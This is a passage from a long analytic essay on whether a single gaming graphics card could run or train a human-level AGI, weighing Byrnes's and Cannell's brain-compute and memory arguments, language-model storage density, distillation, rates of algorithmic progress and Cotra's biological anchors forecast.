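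A mind that has finished learning could then be much smaller than one that is still learning, but an AGI that keeps learning would need some of the spare room. Byrnes guesses that the hypotheses matter for fewer than 1% of the spikes that reach synapses, and that a program could use a compact store the rest of the time. But he also says the distinction gave him a specific reason to worry that bandwidth might be a huge constraint.

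### How densely language models store facts

Even if 10 GB is right, it counts only the information, and a neural network needs more space than that to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how many bits of fact the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

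In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by remembering them. The models stored 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit, so doubling the size of each parameter increased how much they could memorize by only about 9%.

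Later measurements range from under 1 bit per parameter to about 4. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, got 3.95 bits by retraining all the weights of a small model, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for small networks learning random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width, but that result leaves out the table in which the network keeps an entry for every person, place or thing it has to recognise. That table made up 99% of the parameters in their largest test. When they counted everything, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in all but the smaller tests.

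Applied to Byrnes's estimate, the two main sets of measurements give:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Weights needed to store 10 GB | Knowledge that fits in 24 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 8-bit weights | 2 | 40 GB | 6 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 4-bit weights | 0.7 | 57 GB | 4 GB |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | 3.5 | 46 GB | 5 GB |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | 3.8 | 84 GB | 3 GB |

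So a human-level AGI that stored its knowledge the way a language model does wouldn't quite fit on an RTX 4090 even if it needed only 10 GB of knowledge, and if it needed 100 GB, its weights would take up at least 400 GB. Still, the 6 GB of knowledge that would fit is a lot. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits, or 1.75 GB.

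Better training may not improve the density much. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models obscure factual questions and compared 100 open models by release date. For a given number of parameters, newer models answered no more of the questions correctly than older ones. Other researchers have found, however, that reasoning ability per parameter improves quickly. An AGI could get around the limit on knowledge by keeping rarely used facts in ordinary compressed files and looking them up, as people do with books. The card's memory would then have to hold only what the AGI needs while it is thinking.

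### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, replied to Byrnes's essay in the comments under it. He accepts 1e14 as an estimate of how many spikes reach the brain's synapses each second, but disputes that a graphics card rated at 1e14 FLOP/s can do the same work.

The card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are large grids of numbers with few zeros. Brain circuits are sparse, meaning that most of the possible connections between neurons don't exist. Cannell estimates that at most one in ten possible connections exists in the cortex, even among neighbouring neurons. At that density, a matrix covering 1e14 synapses needs 1e15 entries, most of them zero. Updating it 100 times a second takes 1e17 FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s at 32 bits and 150 at 8 bits. He expects the problem to be worse for the cerebellum,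 where connections are even sparser.

Leaving out the zeros doesn't solve the problem. The card would then process only real synapses, but with only one brain to simulate, there is nothing to batch, so every operation has to read a new byte from memory. Cannell's total is 1e14 bytes a second. One card reads 1e12, so the model needs about 100 cards.

That count depends on the firing rate. At Byrnes's preferred 1e13 spikes a second, bandwidth alone would require about ten cards. Storage is a bigger problem, because 1e14 synapses at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 4,000 RTX 4090s. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, did a similar calculation with fewer synapses and got 68 terabytes and 960 data-centre chips, costing perhaps $50 million.

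Cannell thinks Byrnes's 10 GB doesn't answer this, because the amount of information in a circuit doesn't determine the circuit's size. He argues that a design that saves computing is never the most compact one. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in little space, but the computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A tree or lookup table of the same scene is far larger, but finding a point in it takes only a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain uses the large, sparse version of a circuit and language models use the small, dense one. If so, compressing a brain's worth of knowledge to fit on one card would increase the computing it needs.

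### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes rejects the assumption that a program must have a virtual synapse for every real one. Cortical neurons form small columns of about 100 cells, and he expects that a future programmer could write code for what a column does without simulating each neuron. A program could also use a serial number where the brain represents something with a scattered set of active neurons. When the engineer argued that each part of the visual field needs its own copy of the same circuit, Byrnes pointed to existing programs for vision, speech, language and motor control, which need between 100 and 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. None of those programs is a human-level AGI, so they show only that the individual skills don't require as much storage as a brain.

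He also tried to test Cannell's trade-off with numbers. If compact storage costs extra computing, GPT-3 should need many more FLOP than the brain to do a similar amount of thinking. Byrnes compared one pass forward and one backward through GPT-3 with 0.3 seconds of activity in the tenth of the cortex that handles language and concepts, treating each as roughly one thought. Cannell then corrected the figures:

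| FLOP for one "thought" | Byrnes | Cannell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, forward and backward | 3e11 | 8e11 |
| Language areas of the brain, 0.3 seconds | 3e12 | 3e11 to 3e12 |
| Result | GPT-3 needs a tenth as much | Roughly equal |

Cannell is right about GPT-3. Byrnes counted less than 1 FLOP per parameter for each pass, while the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter for both passes together gives 1e12 FLOP, slightly more than Cannell's figure. The range for the brain is wider because Byrnes's preferred inputs give 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain, not 1e14.

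The correction removes GPT-3's advantage but doesn't give the brain the large advantage that Cannell's trade-off seems to require. The correction also counts only arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, a pass through GPT-3 reads 175 GB, while the brain's language areas would use about 3,000 GB in 0.3 seconds at Cannell's rate of one byte per operation. If the two do comparable work, GPT-3's dense design is much better suited to a graphics card. This supports Byrnes only weakly, because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 does as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought.

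Cannell is more confident than Byrnes that the comparison is fair. He cites brain-recording studies in which activity inside language models matches activity in people's language areas, and concludes that the two compute mostly the same thing. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex is a convolutional network, a type that reuses one edge detector across the whole image, but scientists know only of networks that don't reuse detectors. They would find plenty of matching activity and wrongly conclude that the visual cortex was the kind of network they knew.

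Cannell also argues that GPT-3 can be so small because it trained on nearly a thousand times as much text as a person takes in. On this view, the brain's extra synapses let it learn from so little, and a compact AGI would have to give up that ability. Byrnes calls the argument coherent but mostly wrong, though he lowered his probabilities a little after reading Cannell's comments on the draft.

### What the electricity would cost

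Byrnes thinks the brain's low energy use, which Cannell often stresses, hardly matters for whether people would run an AGI. A machine that used 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts, would cost about $2 an hour to power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the minimum wage where Byrnes lives.

An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, according to NVIDIA. At that electricity price, one card costs less than 5 cents an hour to run, and Cannell's 100 cards would cost $4.50 an hour. Buying the cards is the larger expense, at about $160,000 for 100 at the launch price.

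### Models that read only some of their weights

Many newer language models are partly sparse, although Cannell and Byrnes describe language models as dense. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity to store facts was lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size by a factor of only 1.3.

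If the 20 GB model had to read only 8.8% of its weights per token, the bandwidth limit on an RTX 4090 would rise from 50 tokens a second to about 570. This is the trade-off Cannell described, storing more in exchange for less work per step. The design runs on ordinary graphics cards because the weights inside each expert are still dense.

A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory a model needs. Li found that such a model's total number of parameters predicts its factual knowledge better than the number it uses at a time. But the weights don't all have to be in the fastest memory. Byrnes's 10 GB of knowledge would take about 52 GB in such a model, and 28 GB of that would have to go in the PC's main memory. Reading from there at 50 GB a second, the PC could still write about 20 tokens a second. With 100 GB of knowledge, the weights would take more than 500 GB, far more than a gaming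 PC's main memory. Reading the experts from even a fast disk would take several seconds per token.

Byrnes had suggested in 2023 that people's memories work in a similar way. Someone may look at a painting and fail to notice that it resembles a drawing a friend made in eighth grade, then see the resemblance at once when the friend mentions the drawing. If the brain compared every new sight with everything in memory, nobody would need such reminders. He concluded that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment, so an AGI might not have to read all of its stored knowledge either.

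Large blocks are much coarser than the sparsity Cannell has in mind, where individual connections are missing. Current gaming cards benefit little from that kind of sparsity. NVIDIA's feature for sparse matrices at most doubles the 4090's speed, even though the cortex, as Cannell describes it, has at least nine missing connections for every real one. He expects the eventual solution to be neuromorphic chips, which put memory and arithmetic in the same place, as synapses do. A less radical option is to put far more memory on the processor itself. *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) studies processors with gigabytes of such memory, while the 4090's largest on-chip cache holds about 75 megabytes.

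Such hardware could make a brain-like AGI cheap to run, but it wouldn't support Byrnes's claim about a gaming PC from 2023. To support that claim, someone has to find an algorithm that works in large dense blocks and fits the ones it uses most into 24 GB of memory.

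## What do today's models need, and how fast is that falling?

Language models already do their arithmetic in the large dense blocks that gaming cards handle well. The strongest models are far too big for one card, but smaller ones keep matching what only the largest could do a year or so earlier. How much this helps Byrnes's case depends on what the small models still do worse and how much of their ability comes from the large ones.

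### The strongest models of 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a player works out unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. According to MindStudio, the team behind the test cautioned that such a score isn't proof of general intelligence.

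Long practical jobs are harder for these models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In September, the research group Epoch AI ranked Astra first on its general index of ability, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (*Data Insights*). In November, it tested the successors to both models and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (*Our latest work*).

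OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). If each chip sustained 1e15 FLOP/s, which is a guess, the run took about 1e27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar estimate, 1.3e27 FLOP, for pretraining what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. An RTX 4090 running at its full 32-bit rate would need about half a million years to perform 1.3e27 FLOP.

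Astra is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, according to a leak reported by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*. GPT-4 had an estimated 1.8 trillion in 2023. The sizes of open-weight models are public because anyone can download their parameters. One of the largest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

Storing weights at 4 bits takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice. At that density, the weights alone need this much hardware:

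| Model | Parameters | Weights | Blackwell Ultra chips | RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 trillion (rumour) | 5,400 GB | 19 | 169 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,500 GB | 6 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 970 GB | 4 | 31 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 17 GB | 1 | 1 |

*How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found that open-weight models of any size trail the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. The longer lag is probably more accurate, because developers can't easily tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

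### What one gaming card can run

Epoch AI measured how far the best models that fit on one top gaming card lag behind the best models of any size. To decide which models fit, it assumed 4-bit weights and a text of about 8,000 tokens. Under these assumptions, a 27-billion-parameter model fills an RTX 4090, with about 15 GB for the weights, 7 GB for the key-value cache and 2 GB for other software. An RTX 5090 has room for about 40 billion parameters. Epoch fitted a trend line to each group and measured the lag as the distance between the lines in months.

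| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index | LM Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74 | 82 | 51 | – |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | July 2025 | 71 | 81 | 53 | 1,382 |
| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 62 | 74 | 49 | 1,330 |
| o1 (data centre) | December 2024 | 75 | 84 | 52 | 1,398 |
| GPT-5 (data centre) | August 2025 | 85 | 87 | 69 | 1,461 |
| Average lag of card-sized models | | 7.4 months | 7.3 months | 6.3 months | 12.4 months |

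GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers a broader range of subjects. The index combines several benchmarks, including those two, while LM Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer. EXAONE, from the South Korean company LG, came within two points of OpenAI's o1 on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro seven months after o1's release. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer, as the Arena result also suggests.

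Epoch's data end in August 2025, and the lag may have grown since then. In a talk titled *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was 4 to 10 months behind the closed models, his forecast implies a total lag of about two years. This is one person's forecast, but a longer lag would be unsurprising, because the largest models have kept growing while the best gaming card still has 32 GB of memory.

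### What shrinks well and what doesn't

Epoch's data suggest that skill at hard science questions fits into very few parameters. Hunyuan 4B, from the Chinese company Tencent, scores 61 on GPQA Diamond, a test of such questions. That is about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of October 2024. But Hunyuan scores only 52 on MMLU-Pro, a broader test, compared with Claude's 77. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have nearly the same pattern, scoring about 60 on GPQA Diamond and 58 or 59 on MMLU-Pro. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, however, scores 61 and 74, so small models don't always lose this much breadth.

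Obscure facts are a clearer case because Li found that newer models store no more of them than older models of the same size. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card can look these facts up, but it still needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing.

Long tasks need more memory because the key-value cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch notes that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can average 20,000 tokens of output. That increases the cache to about 16 GB, which would leave an RTX 4090 with about 6 GB for weights, enough for 11 billion parameters instead of 27 billion. Developers can shrink the cache, and smaller models need a smaller one, but an agent that works for hours still has to either discard much of the text from its earlier work or use a model with fewer parameters.

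### Small models with large teachers

Many of the best small models get much of their ability from distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's outputs. The large model, called the teacher, answers many questions, often writing out its reasoning, and the small model, called the student, learns to predict that text. This takes far less computing than finding the solutions would, because every example already contains a good solution.

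In January 2025 DeepSeek released a version of Qwen2.5 32B that it had trained on the output of its much larger model R1. This version scored 62 on GPQA Diamond, while the standard version from four months earlier had scored 47. Both have the same number of parameters, so the gain came entirely from training. On the broader MMLU-Pro, the score rose only from 70 to 74.

DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made.

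A distilled model therefore shows that a skill can fit on a gaming card once someone has produced it, but it is poor evidence of how much compute training requires. This gives some support to Byrnes's 2023 claim about running an AGI, but none to his later claim about training one from scratch.

Developers can also reduce the compute a model needs to run by training a small network on far more text than would make the most efficient use of training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that distillation and this kind of overtraining together cut running compute tenfold for every 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. So a model designed for a gaming card may need more training compute than a larger model of equal ability.

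This trade helps explain why AI gets cheaper to use so quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms account for about 3× of that, and the rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that distillation is the main reason for the 3×. Each new generation of large models produces better training data for small models, which can then reach a level of performance that used to require a bigger model. If he is right, running costs will fall this fast only while someone keeps paying for larger training runs.

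### Measuring the fall in training compute

Developers of the largest models use about five times more training compute each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability is falling at the same time. Researchers express that fall as an efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = training compute with the old method ÷ training compute with the new one, at equal performance

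The best-known estimate is about 3× a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

The effective numbers of parameters and tokens are the real numbers multiplied by factors that grow at constant rates. A newer model is therefore treated as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute for a fixed amount of real compute. Ho and colleagues found that it doubled every 8.4 months, which means it grew by a factor of 2.7 each year.

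The estimate is very uncertain. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the doubling time, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The formula also assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any one time, which Ho has since called clearly false. He reports a criticism that true growth could be up to nine times slower. The estimate leaves out post-training, when developers later teach a model to follow instructions and to reason.

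Estimates that include post-training are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and got 16× to 60× a year. A commenter on the essay objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison. Ho's best guess, with post-training included, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

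All these estimates rely on models that developers happened to release. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a typical public training recipe, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and a typical public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of recipe and text, with 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP of compute, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

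At 1e19 FLOP, the newest text gave a 12.0× efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain. The old text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the new text came from the whole web, with a trained program picking out the useful parts. Using the newest text and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or 15× over the six years, which is less than the 44× you would get by multiplying the two separate gains.

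| Estimate | Method | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | New training runs, up to 1e19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to 231 models | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Ho's later best guess | Judgement, including post-training | Recent years | 10× |
| MIRI | Line through the most efficient models | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Patel and Han's figure is the lowest and the most relevant to a gaming card, since an RTX 4090 could do 1e19 FLOP in about 33 hours at full speed. They say it may understate progress at larger scales because some improvements only matter in large models, and others make it practical to handle long texts or use huge clusters but save no FLOP in a small test. But better filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with the good. The supply of web text is also limited, so developers can't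 keep improving their data by filtering it again.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements and the switch from the LSTM, the main earlier design, made training 7.9 times more efficient.

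They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. Early scaling laws had also led developers to make large models too big for the amount of text they trained on, and correcting this in 2022 likewise saved more compute on larger runs.

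Gundlach and colleagues projected these trends to the largest runs of 2023 and could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. But their models had at most 29 million parameters, and the projection extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which Ho calls heroic. If the projection holds, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions came from developers using two older inventions at larger scale.

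*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reached a compatible result from 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Training compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The compute used to train frontier models rose about 5,000-fold in that period, while improvements shared across the field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

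Efficiency mattered much more for weaker models. Among major developers, the compute needed to get 15% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from about 1.3e23 FLOP to 2.5e21. An RTX 4090 could do the smaller amount in just under a year. But Mertens and colleagues counted only the compute used to train each model itself, not the compute used to train any teacher model it learned from.

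It would take much longer before one gaming card could train a model as good as today's best. A card can do 2.6e21 FLOP in a year, about 500,000 times less than the estimate for Mythos 5. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, that gap would close in about six years. At 2.7× a year it would take 13 years, and at 1.57× it would take 29. These figures assume that the efficiency gains carry over to small training runs, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that many of them won't.

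Another possible explanation of the pattern, offered in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were looking for such methods. If so, researchers with only small computers might find different improvements. Nobody has tested this with anything close to the money spent on large models.

### Does human-level AGI need a different kind of algorithm?

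Byrnes expects AGI on a gaming card to come from an algorithm that nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. His main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning system that can do science and run companies, though no current theory explains it well enough to copy.

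By his estimate, more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree and think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. The finding that compute explains most progress at the frontier supports their view, because developers plan to use much more of it. Infobae reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI processors, expects a training run on 400,000 of them, four times as many as Astra used, and says that AGI has already arrived.

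Results from 2026 count against Byrnes's view that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems and worked out unfamiliar environments about as efficiently as people do. OpenAI says it also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Byrnes now seems to have underestimated how much language models could help find the new algorithm, since he predicted in 2025 that they would help only in the way that earlier research software did.

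They haven't refuted him either. The best models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, which is much easier to meet than his test of building a billion-dollar company alone. People who expect scaling to work can reply that these models are improving quickly. But if scaling does work, the first human-level AGI will come from a training run of at least 1e27 FLOP, and a gaming card could at best run a distilled copy of it.

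None of this tests whether an algorithm that needs far less compute exists. Byrnes argues that the history of language models supports his view. He estimates that, apart from better data and engineering, the Transformer's learning methods have improved only about tenfold since 2018, or 30% a year. He concludes that people get close to the limits of a method soon after they find it, so large savings have to come from a new one. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer is the best-measured example of such a change, but it saved the least compute on small training runs. Byrnes's algorithm would have to make its largest savings on runs of that size.

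## How much computing would training take, if the brain is the guide?

People are the only known learners that reach human-level ability with little training compute. To estimate how much they use, multiply the brain's computing rate by the time it takes to grow up:

training compute = FLOP/s × seconds of learning

Twenty years is about 6.3e8 seconds, so training for that long at Byrnes's upper bound of 1e14 FLOP/s would take about 6e22 FLOP. That is a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3 and 1/20,000 of the estimate for Mythos 5.

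| Brain figure | FLOP/s | FLOP in 20 years | Compared with GPT-3 | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 1e15 | 6e23 | 2 times | 240 years |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 1e14 | 6e22 | 1/5 | 24 years |
| Upper bound, divided by 100 | 1e12 | 6e20 | 1/500 | 3 months |
| Byrnes's preferred figure, divided by 100 | 1e11 | 6e19 | 1/5,000 | 9 days |

The times assume that the card runs at its full 32-bit rate throughout. They range from nine days to 240 years, so the claim that one card could train an AGI depends almost entirely on how far you discount the brain figure. Byrnes's factor of 100 is only a safety margin for running an AGI, but training one in months requires it. Without it, training would take slightly longer than a person takes to grow up.

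Using 8-bit arithmetic would cut the 24 years to three, if learning still works at that precision. Learning may also take more computing than thinking. Training a language model takes three times as much arithmetic per token as running it, and Byrnes's allowance of 1 FLOP per spike is too small to include much extra for learning.

Training faster than real time also brings back the memory problem. To fit 20 years of experience into three months, the card has to run the learner at 80 times human speed. An RTX 4090 can read a 10 GB store of knowledge 100 times a second, which at that speed is only about 1.3 times per second of the learner's experience. Batching many strands of experience would get around this, but nobody knows how well a brain-like learner could learn that way, since people have to learn some things in order, such as arithmetic before algebra.

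Byrnes first made the case for cheap training in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took 14 days and about 1e23 FLOP to train. At the same pace, 30 years of brain activity at 1e15 FLOP/s would take 140 days on a small cluster, which he pictured as about 400 chips. He thought it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that such training would cost under $10 million once someone had worked out the brain's learning algorithm.

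A few cards are much more likely to be enough than one. Twenty-four RTX 4090s could do 6e22 FLOP in a year if the work divides well among them. They would have cost about $38,000 at launch.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model might have that much impact without matching people at everything.

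Cotra made six comparisons with biology, known as anchors. Each gives the compute that training would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarises them:

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
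| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within 30 years | 1e37 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 1e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are too low.

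Her lifetime anchor started from the same figure as Byrnes's, 1e24 FLOP. She multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because many neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then raised it again because 1e24 FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019, which several companies could have paid, yet none had produced a transformative model.

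Byrnes answers that no company could buy a training run for an algorithm nobody had discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the inefficiency of machines twice. On his rough figures for 2021 hardware, a computer doing 1e15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, which is already 10,000 times as much as the brain. Another factor of 1,000 would make it 200 megawatts. He expects the true factor to be well below 1. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave can do the work of a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

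David Schneider-Joseph pointed out another weakness in Cotra's comparisons with nature, in a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). She judged machine learning to be roughly 300 times worse than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so we can learn little from them about the algorithms of 2020.

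The neural-network anchors, which carry most of the weight, work differently:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, as it does for language models. The last term, the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but might take years when it runs a company. Cotra allowed anything from one second to 1e9 seconds and considered this her largest source of uncertainty.

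Even the short-horizon figure equals the computing done in 100 million human lifetimes, if each is 30 years at 1e15 FLOP/s. These anchors use the brain only to set the size of the network. The rest of the estimate comes from assuming that the network learns as inefficiently as networks did in 2020, an assumption Byrnes rejects.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* lowered the upper bound to 2e40 FLOP. Neither estimate includes the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment, which rerunning evolution on a computer would also require.

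### What the forecast got right and wrong

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judges that date about 20 years too late, although most of her reasoning held up. Progress came mainly from more computing, and her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close.

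Her large error was in how quickly algorithms improve. Alexander compares her assumptions with later measurements by Epoch AI:

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (hardware and algorithms together) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Over five years, the gap in effective compute grows to a factor of about 230. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, the forecast for AGI moved to 2030.

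Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. That is a 1.7× improvement a year, but she assumed a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a broader task. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become easy, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more gains remain.

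Cotra's source may be the better guide for a gaming card. Patel and Han experimented with training runs small enough for one card and found gains of 1.57× a year, which is close to the AlexNet figure and about half of Epoch's.

The corrected forecast mostly concerns how fast developers gain effective compute, and it provides little evidence about whether the anchors measure what AGI needs. Alexander thinks the most plausible anchor is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, and that using it alone barely changes the result. He rules out a horizon of seconds because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But the horizon is how much experience a network needs to tell whether a change helped, which isn't the same as how long a task takes a person.

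*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) rejects the whole method. Averaging several guesses removes random error only if the process that produced them is sound, and the essay takes the evolution anchor as a sign that the process was unsound. Nematodes account for over 90% of that anchor's computing, yet what individual worms computed had no bearing on how humans evolved. The essay also argues that Cotra's model missed the gains from letting an AI work longer on each question. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about 100 times that of the one before. One commenter replied that these gains matter little in the long run, because letting an AI think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

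Today's models provide a rough check on the anchors. If algorithms improved 3× a year from 2020 to 2026, the 1.3e27 FLOP estimated for Mythos 5 is equivalent to about 1e30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 100 times Cotra's lifetime anchor and a hundredth of her short-horizon one. Since the best models still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, the lifetime anchor looks too low for language models, though it could still be far too high for an algorithm that learns as people do.

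### Cannell's rival model

Jacob Cannell, who disputed Byrnes's memory estimate, has a simpler theory. He proposes that a learner's ability follows the total computing it does while learning, whether it is a brain or a program, as long as its memory is roughly in proportion to its data:

ability ∝ operations per second × seconds of learning

His estimates include these:

| Learner | Total operations |
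|---|---|
| Honey bee | 1e17 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
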